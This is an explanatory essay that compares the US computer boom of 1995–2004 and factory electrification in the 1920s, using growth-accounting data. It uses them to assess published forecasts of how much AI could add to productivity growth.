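# Past productivity surges as benchmarks for AI: electrification and the computer boom

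## How a productivity surge is measured: the US computer boom of 1995–2004

Productivity is the ratio of what an economy produces to what it uses in production, and over long periods its growth determines how fast average incomes can rise. Forecasters have little direct evidence of how much AI could add to that growth across whole economies, or when, so many of them look to two older technologies, electric power in factories and the computer. Each preceded a productivity surge, a period of years when productivity grew clearly faster than before. In 2026, the University of Chicago economist Chad Syverson estimated that such technologies had historically added 1 to 1.5 percentage points to annual growth for a decade or two. The US computer boom of about 1995 to 2004 shows more clearly than electrification what such an estimate measures, because the statistics for those years are detailed enough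 to separate, at least roughly, the effect of computers from everything else.

### The accounting

Labor productivity is output per hour worked. An hour's work can come to yield more for several reasons, and growth accounting is the standard method for telling them apart. Workers may have more machines, buildings or software to work with; that is capital deepening, growth in the amount of capital available per hour worked. The workforce may become better educated or more experienced, which economists record as a change in labor quality. Whatever growth remains is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that neither more labor nor more capital explains. In symbols, much as Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013), in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?*, write it for American business outside farming:

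$$g_Y - g_H = \sum_j \alpha_j\,(g_{K_j} - g_H) + \alpha_L\, g_q + g_{TFP}$$

Each g is an annual growth rate. Y is output, H is hours worked, K_j is the stock of one type of capital, such as computers or buildings, and q is labor quality. The weights α_j and α_L are the shares of income that go to owners of capital of type j and to workers. Income shares can serve as weights if markets are competitive, so that each input earns what it adds to output. In the boom years, labor received about 70 percent of income and capital about 30 percent. If capital per hour grows 4 percent a year, it adds 0.3 × 4, or 1.2 percentage points, to annual labor productivity growth.

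TFP deserves some suspicion because nobody measures it directly. New technology raises it, but so do better management, the movement of workers from less productive firms to more productive ones, an unusually busy year and errors in the data. *Pro-Productivity Policies for the US Economy* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) repeats economists' old description of TFP as "a measure of our ignorance".

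Electricity and computers are the usual examples of a general-purpose technology, one that is used across most of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the sectors that use it. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the idea in 1995, and the last criterion matters most to their argument. In a passage quoted in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999), they describe "innovational complementarities", meaning that research in the industries that use a technology becomes more productive as the technology improves. The electric motor, for example, cut energy costs and also let engineers design more efficient factories. Other scholars have applied the label freely, to technologies ranging from the waterwheel to the laser, and David and Wright doubted that history had been long enough for so many separate revolutions.

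How much a technology adds to growth in a good year is separate from how long it keeps adding to growth. Suppose output per hour normally grows 2 percent a year, and something raises that to 3 percent for ten years. After those ten years, output per hour is about 10 percent higher than it would otherwise have been (1.03¹⁰ ÷ 1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.10). If growth then returns to 2 percent, the gap stays at about 10 percent, which is called a level effect. If growth instead stays at 3 percent, the gap widens to 22 percent after twenty years and 34 percent after thirty, which is called a growth effect. The two cases look identical in the statistics for the first ten years.

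In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) use the light bulb as an example of a level effect. It made workplaces brighter and safer, but it stopped contributing directly to growth once every workplace had it. They expect a general-purpose technology to raise growth for longer because each improvement, and each invention that builds on it, starts another such gain before the previous one has run out. On this view, a long surge consists of overlapping level effects and ends when new ones stop arriving.

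### From 1.5 percent to 3 and back

Byrne and colleagues applied the identity to the years before, during and after the boom. The figures below give growth in percent a year and the contribution of each source in percentage points a year. IT here means computer hardware, software and communications equipment, and the chips in them.

| | 1974–95 | 1995–2004 | 2004–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor productivity growth | 1.56 | 3.06 | 1.56 |
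| Capital deepening: IT | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Capital deepening: other capital | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Labor quality | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| TFP, all business | 0.56 | 1.62 | 0.48 |
| of which in making IT | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| of which in all other business | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.06 |

(The table omits small corrections for the business cycle and for the cost of installing new equipment, so the TFP lines do not add up exactly.)

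Growth in output per hour nearly doubled during the computer boom, then fell back to its earlier rate. On these figures, nine years of growth at an extra 1.5 percentage points a year left output per hour about 14 percent higher than the old trend would have, but did not permanently raise its growth rate.

IT contributes to measured productivity growth in two ways, when firms buy it and when the industries that make it become more efficient. Faster growth of IT capital accounted for 0.37 percentage point of the acceleration and faster total factor productivity (TFP) growth in IT production for 0.36, a total of 0.73 point, or just under half. Most of the rest, 0.77 point, came from faster TFP growth in the rest of the business sector, and the debate about the boom is largely about that number. It may include gains from reorganizing work in ways that computers made possible, as well as gains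 that had little to do with computers.

It is surprising that IT could supply even half, given how small it was. Computer hardware earned only about 1.5 percent of business income during the boom, according to Byrne and colleagues, so hardware per hour worked had to grow by about 25 percent a year to contribute 0.38 percentage point. Firms bought hardware at that pace because prices were falling so quickly. Relative to prices in the rest of business, chip prices fell about 43 percent a year during the boom, compared with 26 percent a year before it. Growth accountants also use these prices to estimate TFP growth in making IT. When an industry's prices fall faster than its input costs, they infer that it has become more efficient. This inference is imperfect. *Explaining a Productive Decade* (Oliner, Sichel and Stiroh, 2007) points to evidence that chipmakers' markups narrowed between 1995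 and 2001, so some of the measured technical progress was actually the effect of competition.

Oliner and colleagues also split the period at 2000, and the sources of faster growth differ between the two halves. From 1973–95 to 1995–2000, productivity growth rose from 1.47 to 2.51 percent a year, and IT's contribution rose by 1.10 points, more than the entire increase. After 2000, firms cut their IT spending and IT's contribution fell by 0.72 point, but productivity growth rose again, to 2.86 percent in 2000–06, as TFP growth outside the IT industries rose from 0.36 to 1.17 percent a year. Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh (2007), in *A Retrospective Look at the U.S. Productivity Growth Resurgence*, found the same pattern using a broader measure of the private economy. They credit IT with almost 80 percent of the late-1990s acceleration, but with only 24 percent of the difference in productivity growth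 between 2000–05 and the slow years before 1995.

Computers could also have driven the second half of the boom, with a delay, if firms spent the early 2000s learning to use what they had bought in the late 1990s. Oliner and colleagues looked for signs of this across industries but found few. Before 2000, industries with more IT capital had larger productivity gains, but that link then disappeared. The industries whose profits had fallen furthest by 2001 tended to have the largest gains over the next few years, which suggests one-time cost cutting under pressure. One result does favor the computer explanation. When the same researchers count spending on intangible capital, such as new business processes, as investment, productivity growth looks stronger in the late 1990s and weaker after 2000, so less of the TFP jump belongs to the later period. IT's role up to 2000 is about as well established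 as anything in this literature, while its role after 2000 is a conjecture with some support. That makes 0.73 point roughly a floor for what computers contributed over the whole boom, and 1.5 points roughly a ceiling.

### Why the size of the boom depends on who is counting

Published figures for the rise in productivity growth during the boom range from 0.8 percentage points, which Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel apply to AI, to more than 1.5. Jorgenson and Stiroh (2000), writing during the boom, cited official figures showing a rise of one point. Baily and colleagues use the most recent official data, which show a rise of 1.7 points.

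| | Before | During | Rise | IT's part of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jorgenson and Stiroh | 1.6 (1990–95) | 2.6 (1995–98) | 1.0 | |
| Oliner and colleagues | 1.47 (1973–95) | 2.51 (1995–2000) | 1.04 | 1.10 |
| Jorgenson and colleagues | 1.49 (1973–95) | 2.70 (1995–2000) | 1.21 | 0.95 |
| Byrne and colleagues | 1.56 (1974–95) | 3.06 (1995–2004) | 1.50 | 0.73 |
| Baily and colleagues | 1.55 (1973–95) | 3.26 (1995–2004) | 1.71 | |

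Much of the spread between estimates comes from their end dates. An estimate that stops in 2000 misses the fastest years and makes the boom look as if it came from computers alone. Estimates also differ because some series include farms or the services of owner-occupied housing, and because the statistical agencies keep revising all of them. The largest difference is between the total acceleration and IT's part of it. In Byrne and colleagues' figures, 1.50 points is both the total acceleration and IT's whole contribution to growth in 1995–2004. But IT was already contributing 0.77 point before 1995, so a forecaster who wants to know what the boom added has to subtract that from IT's contribution.

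"Roughly one point" is therefore a compromise. It matches the total acceleration of the late 1990s, but it is too low for the full boom, when the total was 1.5 points. It is also too high for IT's part in the full boom, which growth accounting puts at 0.73 points. Over nine years, an extra 0.73 points a year raises output per hour by 7 percent, while an extra 1.5 points raises it by 14 percent.

Two doubts about the total have turned out to be fairly small. Robert Gordon, the boom's best-known skeptic, argued in 2000 that a sizable part of it was an ordinary business-cycle upswing. But Baily and colleagues report that the acceleration looks much the same after using the economist John Fernald's method to remove changes in how hard firms work their staff and machines. The second doubt is about errors in import and export prices, which Byrne and colleagues cite an estimate of as about one-eighth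 of the pickup, or roughly 0.2 percentage point.

The surge was not visible at first. Jorgenson and colleagues found in old press releases that in early 1997 the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the official figures, put productivity growth for 1996 at 0.8 percent. A year later the estimate was 1.9 percent, and by 2007 it was 2.7. In January 1997 the Congressional Budget Office, which projects growth for the federal budget, expected productivity to grow about 1.2 percent a year over the coming decade. In January 2001 it expected 2.7 percent. Anyone relying on the first published figures to spot an AI surge would probably recognize it a year or more late.

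### The industries behind it

Official TFP figures compiled by Baily and colleagues show large changes in a few industries. TFP in computers and electronic products grew 7.4 percent a year in 1987–95, 10.3 percent in 1995–2004 and 2.2 percent from 2004 to 2023. In wholesale and retail trade, it grew 1.6, 2.6 and 0.2 percent a year over the same periods. Productivity in construction got worse throughout. In finance and real estate, TFP fell slightly during the boom, even though both industries used computers heavily.

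Chips had been improving for decades before 1995, so Baily and colleagues look to competition to explain the timing of the surge. In the 1990s AMD began selling processors comparable to Intel's, and Intel responded by releasing faster generations sooner. PC makers, most of which built to the standard set by IBM's machine, also competed on price. Cheaper computers widened the market for software, and better software gave firms more reason to buy computers. The spread of the internet also increased investment in networks.

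Retail is the clearest case of an industry that used computers to change how it worked. Large retailers such as Wal-Mart and Costco ran their supply chains with the new computer systems, expanded across the country and took business from smaller, less productive shops. Much of the productivity gain came from this replacement, which a strong economy made easier. The gain from replacement was limited because each shop could be displaced only once.

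### The same computers in Europe

Europe had no comparable surge, although its firms could buy the same machines. Part of the reason is that the United States made so much of the equipment. Baily and colleagues attribute the US surge primarily to the country's role in the global IT industry. But US productivity growth also accelerated strongly in sectors that used IT but didn't produce it, and equipment production doesn't explain those gains.

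In *Americans Do I.T. Better*, Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2007) tested whether the American advantage came from being located in the United States, with its large market and particular regulations. If it did, American-owned establishments abroad should not have had the same advantage. But in Britain, US multinationals were more productive than other multinationals, mainly because they got more out of their IT. The productivity of an establishment's IT also rose after a US multinational bought it, but not after a multinational from elsewhere did. In the 2012 version of the study, which combines data on firms' IT from across Europe with a survey of management practices, Bloom and colleagues trace most of the American advantage to tougher "people management", which covers how firms hire, promote, reward and dismiss staff.

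Buyers choose which establishments to take over, and American buyers may have been better at picking ones with room to improve. But it is hard to blame European conditions alone, since other foreign buyers faced the same conditions. The computer boom took place in a country that both built the technology and had firms ready to reorganize around it, so a benchmark based on it is probably too high for a country that only buys the technology.

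### Why it ended

In a lecture on the slowdown after 2004, Sichel listed the main possible causes: the housing bubble and financial crisis, a general decline in innovation, and the end of the IT revolution. Productivity growth slowed before the crisis began, so the crisis may have prolonged the weakness but cannot have started it.

Some economists suspected that the slowdown after 2004 was an illusion because official statistics missed the value of smartphones and other new digital products. Byrne and co-authors (2016) tested this by correcting the figures for known errors. The corrections raise growth after 2004, but they raise it more for 1995–2004, when the United States still made much of the hardware whose prices are mismeasured. The slowdown is therefore slightly larger in the corrected figures than in the official ones.

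Part of the explanation is that hardware production moved abroad. The share of computers, communications equipment and chips in US business output fell by more than 70 percent from its peak in 2000, and much of the contribution from making IT disappeared with it. Baily and colleagues find that manufacturing supplied about half of all TFP growth between 1987 and 2004 but has supplied none since. Offshoring does not explain the whole decline, because American firms could still buy computers made abroad, yet TFP growth outside the IT industries dropped by 0.84 point, nearly as much as the 0.86-point drop in IT's entire contribution.

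Gordon explained that half of the slowdown by arguing that the computer revolution had delivered its main gains in about a decade and was mostly over. Byrne and colleagues disagreed in 2013. They argued that chips were still improving quickly and that the economy might only be pausing between the era of the personal computer and that of mobile devices and constant connection. They projected productivity growth of 1.8 percent a year, with 2.5 percent possible if faster progress in IT set off innovation elsewhere. Syverson's figures show growth staying at about 1.5 percent through the 2010s, so Gordon was closer, at least for that decade.

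Forecasts made in 2007 missed by more. Jorgenson and colleagues projected productivity growth of 2.5 percent a year for the following decade. Oliner and colleagues projected 2.25 percent, with an error range of 1.25 to 3.25 percent. Actual growth was near the bottom of that range.

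## Why electrification took decades to raise productivity

For years before the computer boom, economists wondered why productivity growth had slowed even as American firms bought more computers. Paul David's *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000) puts US total factor productivity growth at about 1.4 percent a year from 1890 to 1966 and 0.04 percent a year from 1966 to 1989. In a July 1987 book review, the MIT economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The puzzle became known as the Solow paradox.

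Some economists thought the statistics were missing the gains from computers, and others thought enthusiasts had oversold the technology. David thought it was too early to tell, and in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) he supported this with the history of the dynamo, the machine that generates electricity. He had written in *Computer And Dynamo* (1989) that people in 1900 could have said dynamos were "everywhere but in the economic statistics". The electric lamp dates from 1879 and Edison's first central power stations from 1881. Yet in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove machinery in American factories. Their share reached about half only two decades later, and factory productivity began to rise rapidly in the 1920s. David estimated that the American economy of the late 1980s was about as computerized as its factories had been electrified at the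 start of the century.

### From line shafts to unit drive

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) reconstructs what happened inside the factories from the reports of engineers who worked there. In a steam-powered factory, one engine usually drove all the machines. Belts connected the engine to line shafts, which were iron or steel rods about three inches thick that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. More belts connected the shafts to the machines. The shafts and belts turned from morning to night, however few machines were in use. A broken shaft could stop a room or the entire plant. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if that meant carrying work back and forth across the building.

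The first factories to use electric drive replaced only the engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in the 1890s, a single motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts. The motor let the owners use cheap water power from a dam upriver, but it changed nothing on the factory floor.

Group drive went further by dividing the shafting into short lengths, each with its own motor and group of machines. General Electric's works in Schenectady ran about 40 shops this way, with 43 motors. A department could switch off its motor when it had no work, and firms typically used 20 to 25 percent less coal. But fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of a product's cost, so even at the top of both ranges, the saving was less than 1 percent of total cost.

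Under unit drive, each machine had its own motor and the shafts disappeared. This usually cost more to install than group drive. A group motor had to handle only the average load of its machines, while each individual motor had to handle its machine's peak load, so unit drive often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity. But managers could now place machines in the order the work moved through the plant. Cranes could travel overhead where belts had been, and a breakdown stopped only one machine. Roofs no longer had to carry heavy shafting, so firms could put up lighter buildings. David and Wright add that these buildings were more often single-story, and that materials flowed through them faster and more reliably.

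In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarized manufacturers' reports on electric drive. Many manufacturers said output rose by 20 to 30 percent or more with the same floor space, machines and workers. Firms that were pleased with their motors were probably more likely to report, so the average factory may well have gained less. Still, gains of roughly that size were much larger than the saving on coal, and they came from rearranging the work.

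### Why factory owners waited

Although unit drive was much better, it did not become common until the 1920s. David and Wright's main explanation is that owners of old plants that still worked had little reason to replace them. Suppose an old steam-driven plant makes a part for 90 cents in wages, fuel and materials. A new electric plant could make it for 75 cents, plus 20 cents per part to pay for the new building and equipment. The owner does better to keep the old plant, since 90 cents is less than the new plant's total of 95. A firm with no plant yet would choose electricity, because it has to pay for a building either way. Electrification therefore spread only as old factories wore out or industries expanded, and the high investment of the 1920s sped it up.

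Power also had to become cheap. In 1909, factories generated the electricity for 64 percent of their motor capacity themselves. By 1919, utilities supplied the electricity for 57 percent, having built large steam turbines and connected whole regions to them. David and Wright add that utilities largely escaped regulation by town governments, which made it easier to finance regional networks. According to David, the real price of electric power fell by 1.3 percent a year from 1892 to 1902, 6.8 percent a year over the next decade, and 10 percent a year from 1912 to 1920.

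The machines were another obstacle. Toolmakers had always built them to run off a belt, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30 percent of their models for unit drive. A 1928 textbook still described the built-in motor as a trend. Engineers also disagreed about whether unit drive was always the better choice. As late as 1926, a General Electric engineer wrote that it was hard to choose between the two systems without knowing all the operating conditions.

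The surge also came late for an arithmetic reason. David showed that a cost-saving technology adds most to TFP growth only after it has passed 50 percent adoption. If a method halves costs, raising its share of production from 0 to 10 percent cuts average cost by 5 percent. Raising its share from 50 to 60 percent cuts average cost from 75 to 70 percent of its original level, a drop of 6.7 percent. The same ten-point increase produces a larger percentage drop because costs are already lower. Adoption also tends to be fastest around the halfway mark. The calculation assumes that every adopter gets the full benefit at once. A mill that attached a motor to its old line shaft did not, so the real delay was probably longer.

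### The surge of the 1920s

For about three decades before the 1920s, total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew less than 1 percent a year. From 1919 to 1929 it grew more than 5 percent a year. According to figures from the economist John Kendrick, which Devine reproduces, factories produced 64 percent more in 1929 than in 1919, with 5 percent fewer hours of work and only 8 percent more capital.

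David and Wright asked whether a few booming industries were responsible for the 1920s productivity surge. They used the economist Arnold Harberger's distinction between "yeast" growth, in which productivity rises across all industries together, and "mushroom" growth, in which it rises in scattered industries for unrelated reasons. The 1920s resembled the yeast pattern. Total factor productivity grew faster than in the previous decade in 13 of 14 major industry groups, and the exception was transportation equipment, where it had already been growing exceptionally fast.

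In the 1920s, capital per unit of output also fell in 15 of the 17 industry groups David and Wright examined. It had risen in all 17 between 1899 and 1909, and in 12 over the following decade. Unit drive would be expected to lower it, because it did away with shafting and heavy buildings and got more work out of the same machines.

Kendrick estimated that TFP grew 76 percent over the decade in manufacturing but about 22 percent in the private domestic economy as a whole. Manufacturing's 5 percent a year is therefore the wrong benchmark for national growth.

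### How much of it was electricity

David and Wright credit changes in the labor market as well as electricity. In the decade before 1914, more than a million Europeans a year had immigrated to the United States. The First World War interrupted this, and new laws then ended it. After 1920, industrial workers' hourly wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often. These changes could have raised output per hour even without new electric motors.

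But output per unit of capital also rose, and the industries with the largest gains in capital productivity tended to have the largest gains in labor productivity. If more expensive labor had been the only cause, firms should have replaced workers with machinery, and output per unit of capital should have fallen. I think the rise in both is the best evidence that electricity raised productivity, though better factory organization in general could also explain it. Ford's assembly line spread during the same decade, as did mechanized materials handling, which David and Wright say did not require electricity. They treat both as part of electrification, but counting them as separate inventions would give electricity a smaller share of the productivity gains.

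Comparisons between industries offer only modest support for David's explanation. Edquist and Henrekson (2006), in *Technological Breakthroughs and Productivity Growth*, report that across 15 American industries, growth in "secondary" motor capacity accounts for about 25 percent of the variation in how much TFP growth accelerated. A benefit that all industries shared equally would not show up in such a comparison, so the low figure does not refute David. The measure is also crude. David uses secondary motors as a stand-in for unit drive, but Edquist and Henrekson define them as motors that run on electricity generated inside the plant, and such a motor could also turn a group shaft. According to Devine, nobody collected comprehensive data on which factories used which system.

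David and Wright found a similar pattern in Britain, where capital per unit of output fell in every manufacturing group between 1924 and 1937. They concluded that Britain, as a follower, had electrified faster than the United States once the process was under way. Yet TFP growth in British manufacturing rose only from 0.6 percent a year before 1914 to 1.9 percent in 1924–37. They attribute much of the difference between the two countries to their workforces. American firms had long paid high wages and could hire high school graduates who were used to learning new routines, while Britain's apprenticeship system was declining without a replacement.

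Ristuccia and Solomou, in *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, dispute that Britain caught up with America in electrification. They found that American factories used about three times as much electricity per worker as European ones for most of the period between the wars. British manufacturers also paid roughly 50 percent more for electricity than American ones in 1935. On these figures, British factories had electrified less intensively, which makes Britain's smaller productivity gain less puzzling.

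Ristuccia and Solomou found no general productivity boost from electrification across the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan. Across 108 British industries in the early 1930s, they found at best a moderate link between electricity use and labor productivity. Their earlier paper, *Electricity Diffusion and Trend Acceleration in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity*, however, had found that productivity growth accelerated along with electrification in all the countries they studied except Germany. Edquist and Henrekson report that labor productivity growth in Swedish factories nearly doubled, from 1.5 percent a year in 1896–1910 to 2.9 percent in 1910–35, but the industries that added the most motor capacity did not have the fastest productivity growth in the 1920s.

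Other critics question how much the 1920s owed to any single technology, or how special the decade was. Field (2006), in *Technological Change and U.S. Productivity Growth in the Interwar Years*, finds that manufacturing supplied 83 percent of TFP growth in the private economy outside farming between 1919 and 1929. Overall TFP growth was even faster from 1929 to 1941. It was only half as fast in manufacturing as it had been in the 1920s, but transportation, utilities and distribution were improving as well. *The Great Depression’s Hidden Economic Miracle* (2026) restates Field's case that the 1930s were the most technologically progressive decade of the century. Gerben Bakker, Nicholas Crafts and Pieter Woltjer reject that ranking in *A Vision of the Growth Process in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, which presents new TFP estimates for 1899 to 1941. They also reject the yeast explanation,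 in which growth spreads from a dominant technology such as electricity. They find that growth was broad but came from many different sources of innovation.

This breadth persuaded David and Wright that there was a common cause, but Bakker and colleagues consider it consistent with many separate causes. Electricity very probably made the redesigned factory practical, and the fall in capital per unit of output is hard to explain without that redesign. Electricity's share of the 5 percentage points is still unknown.

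### The productivity J-curve

In David's explanation, the gains themselves came late because the redesigned factories did. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson have proposed that a new technology can also seem disappointing at first because of how productivity is measured. A general-purpose technology requires substantial supporting investment. *The Economic Impact of Historically Transformative Technologies* (2019) lists redesigned business processes, new products and business models, and retrained workers. National statistics record much of the cost of this work but little of the value it creates. Measured productivity therefore dips while firms are investing and rises steeply when the investment produces returns, which gives the productivity J-curve its name.

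A hypothetical firm has 100 workers, each of whom makes goods worth $100,000 a year. For two years, five of them stop making goods and redesign how the firm works. In this example, the redesign is worth as much as the goods those five would otherwise have made. In the third year they return to production, and the new methods raise everyone's output by 4 percent.

| | Before | Years 1 and 2 (each) | Year 3 |
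|---|---|---|---|
| Goods produced ($ million) | 10.0 | 9.5 | 10.4 |
| Unrecorded investment ($ million) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| True output ($ million) | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.4 |
| Measured output per worker ($) | 100,000 | 95,000 | 104,000 |

Measured productivity falls by 5 percent in the first year, though the firm is producing as much value as before. In the third year, measured productivity jumps by 9.5 percent, though the true increase is 4 percent. The statistics overstate TFP growth by even more, because part of that 4 percent is a return on the $1 million the firm spent on its redesign, which they do not count as capital.

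The computer boom partly fits this pattern, because when Oliner and colleagues adjusted for intangible capital, some of the boom's productivity growth moved from after 2000 to the late 1990s.

The J-curve probably explains less about electrification. If the firm in the example kept five people on redesign permanently, its measured productivity would drop once and then grow at the usual rate. Hidden investment could have held down measured growth for three decades only by taking up an ever larger share of the economy. Few factories can have been redesigning around electricity in 1899, when electric motors supplied less than 5% of factory power. The J-curve may matter more for the 1910s, when electric drive rose from about a quarter of capacity to just over half, but that is a guess without an estimate of what factories spent on reorganization.

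### What the parallel can support

The length of the lag depends on the starting date. Edquist and Henrekson put the lag at 40 to 50 years for electrification, counting from the first commercial power stations. David notes that the main technical components of a universal electricity supply system were not in place until around 1902 or 1903. The productivity surge began less than twenty years after that.

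The two technologies spread at similar rates. From 1899 to 1914, secondary motors' share of factory power grew 26.2 percent a year. From 1979 to 1997, computers' share of the services that American businesses got from their equipment grew 26.4 percent a year, although David had to extrapolate the last few years. He used the match to answer critics who thought computers were spreading too fast for the comparison to be useful. But he also wrote that such matches are more likely to be coincidences than signs of the same underlying cause.

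David and Wright gave the same warning in 1999, when the computer boom was already under way. They argued that the history of the dynamo was a good reason not to be disappointed in computers too soon, but could not show that a surge had to come or how quickly computers would spread. They wrote that one "cannot simply infer the detailed future shape of the diffusion path" from earlier episodes, because that path depends on what businesses and governments decide to do and what they come to expect along the way.

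## How the two episodes are turned into forecasts for AI

Some economists have used the two surges to estimate AI's effect on productivity growth. The simplest method is to measure how much productivity growth rose in an earlier surge and add the same amount to today's growth rate.

### Past surges as a template

In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) based their forecasts for AI on economy-wide labor productivity figures, using European data for electricity and US data for computers. The table gives productivity growth in percent a year and the rise in that growth in percentage points.

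| | Before | During | After | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity in Europe | 1.8 (1899–1913) | 3.1 (1921–32) | 1.4 (1933–38) | 1.3 |
| Computers in the United States | 1.4 (1984–95) | 2.2 (1996–2007) | 1.0 (2008–17) | 0.8 |

One forecast based on the two episodes is that AI should add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the decade from 2024. After ten years, output per hour would be roughly 8 to 14 percent higher than without AI. The forecasters put France's potential productivity growth at 0.5 percent a year, so even the lower figure would more than double it.

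Growth fell back after both surges, and Aghion and Bunel expect the same once the whole economy has adopted AI, so they forecast a level effect. Their forecast leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up research, which they think could raise growth permanently but don't try to quantify. They also argue that the technology giants that grew up during the computer boom later slowed growth by discouraging new firms from entering their markets. They see a similar danger with AI, and this time the obstacle is present from the start because those giants already control much of the data and computing power that AI needs.

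Neither subtraction uses any facts about AI. The answer would be the same for any technology that someone judged comparable to electricity or computers, so the whole forecast depends on that judgment.

### Building the estimate from tasks

Aghion and Bunel also made a task-based estimate, which starts from the share of work tasks that AI affects and the cost it saves on each. They took the method from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. It relies on Hulten's theorem, a result in growth accounting: when one part of the economy becomes slightly cheaper to run, TFP rises by the saving multiplied by that part's share of GDP. The calculation has four terms:

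$$\text{TFP gain} = \text{exposed share} \times \text{profitable share} \times \text{labor cost saving} \times \text{labor share}$$

Aghion and Bunel assume that tasks worth 60 percent of GDP are exposed to AI, meaning AI could do them or speed them up. Firms find AI worth paying for in half of those tasks, or 30 percent of GDP, where it cuts labor costs by 40 percent. Since labor makes up 57 percent of the cost of these tasks, their total cost falls by about 23 percent. Multiplying 30 percent by 23 percent gives a TFP gain of about 6.8 percent over ten years, or 0.68 points a year.

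| | Aghion and Bunel | Range they consider | Acemoglu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share of GDP | 0.60 | 0.185–0.68 | 0.20 |
| Share of exposed tasks where AI pays | 0.50 | 0.23–0.80 | 0.23 |
| Labor cost saving | 0.40 | 0.27–0.40 | 0.27 |
| Labor share | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Added TFP growth (points a year) | 0.68 | 0.07–1.24 | 0.07 |

The two estimates differ by a factor of ten, although no single input differs by more than a factor of three. Acemoglu takes his 23 percent from a study of computer vision, which found that US firms would profit from automating only that share of the exposed tasks at current costs. Aghion and Bunel assume that computing gets 22 percent cheaper every year, which would raise the share to about half within a decade. They estimate the labor saving by averaging studies of programmers, analysts and customer service agents. Acemoglu leaves out the programmers,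 who gained the most, because the study tested them on such a narrow task.

Aghion and Bunel call 0.68 points a year their median estimate, but it comes from a scenario in which they chose high values for two of the inputs. The midpoints of their ranges give about 0.43 points a year.

The task-based figure looks lower than the historical one partly because it measures growth in TFP, while the historical figure measures growth in labor productivity, which also rises when firms add capital. If firms add capital in step with output, 0.68 points of TFP growth becomes about 1 point of labor productivity growth (0.68 divided by labor's share of national income, which is about 0.7), within the historical range of 0.8 to 1.3. This agreement is weak support, however, because the task-based method can give anything from 0.07 to 1.24 points, which makes it hard to contradict.

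Forecasts that make bolder assumptions about AI can predict larger gains than either surge produced. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI developer Anthropic's institute, considers three scenarios for the years to 2030. According to MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, the modest scenario adds about 0.12 percentage points a year to TFP growth and the extreme one adds 2.1. In the extreme scenario, GDP growth reaches 15 percent a year by 2030. A forecast that copies past surges cannot produce a figure that high, regardless of what AI can do.

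### Goldman Sachs: tasks for the size, history for the timing

In *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (2023), Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at the investment bank Goldman Sachs derived their AI forecast of 1.5 percentage points a year by analysing work tasks. The forecast is often cited as if it came from history, because it matches the bank's estimate of the earlier surges.

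They started with O*NET, a database that describes the work done in more than 900 US occupations. They judged 13 of its 39 types of work activity to be exposed to AI, and assumed that AI could do tasks up to level 4 on a seven-level scale of difficulty. Working out the interest cost of financing a new building is a level 4 task. On these assumptions, AI could automate about a quarter of current work. It would displace about 7 percent of workers, most of whom would find new jobs only slightly less productive than their old ones. Workers whose jobs were partly exposed would become more productive at about the rate found in studies of firms that had adopted earlier kinds of AI. Together, these effects would add about 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth for ten years.

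The result depends heavily on how difficult a task AI is assumed to be able to do. If AI can manage only level 2 tasks, such as skimming a short article for its main point, the gain falls to 0.3 points. At level 6 it rises to 2.9. If adoption takes thirty years instead of ten, the baseline gain falls to 0.5 points a year, because the same total is spread over more years.

Hatzius and colleagues use history to check that 1.5 points is plausible and to judge when the gains might start. They write that the productivity booms from the electric motor and the personal computer each began about 20 years after the breakthrough, when roughly half of US businesses had adopted the technology. The 20 years is a loose average. They date the electric motor to about 1890 and the personal computer to 1981, while Goldman Sachs strategists, in a separate analysis, date the booms to 1919–29 and 1996–2005. Together,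 these dates give lags of about 29 and 15 years.

The adoption threshold is better supported, because the largest gains in David's arithmetic also come after 50 percent adoption. But two cases can't establish that the threshold is half rather than, say, a third. When a technology reaches the threshold also depends on what counts as adoption. The Taftville textile mill had adopted electricity without changing anything on its factory floor. A survey that counts every firm with a chatbot subscription could show AI passing 50 percent long before many firms have reorganized their work.

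### Why 1.5 points became 0.4

In October 2023, Goldman added AI to its long-term growth forecasts. According to Advisor Perspectives' *Goldman lifts US global long term growth forecasts on AI boost* (2023), the bank expected AI to add 0.1 points to US GDP growth in 2027, rising to 0.4 points in 2034, which is still much less than 1.5 points. It expected the economy to grow 2.3 percent in 2034.

Goldman Sachs gives two main reasons for the reduction. The first is double counting, because it had already assumed in its forecasts that new technology would keep arriving, and investment in information technology had driven much of the productivity growth of the previous 20 to 30 years. Suppose a forecaster expects productivity to grow 1.5 percent a year, including 0.6 points from new software. If AI adds 1.5 points but replaces that software, growth rises to 2.4 percent, not 3. The second reason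 is that TFP growth tends to slow as countries develop, so part of AI's contribution only offsets that slowdown. Adoption also takes time, so AI may not have its full effect by 2034.

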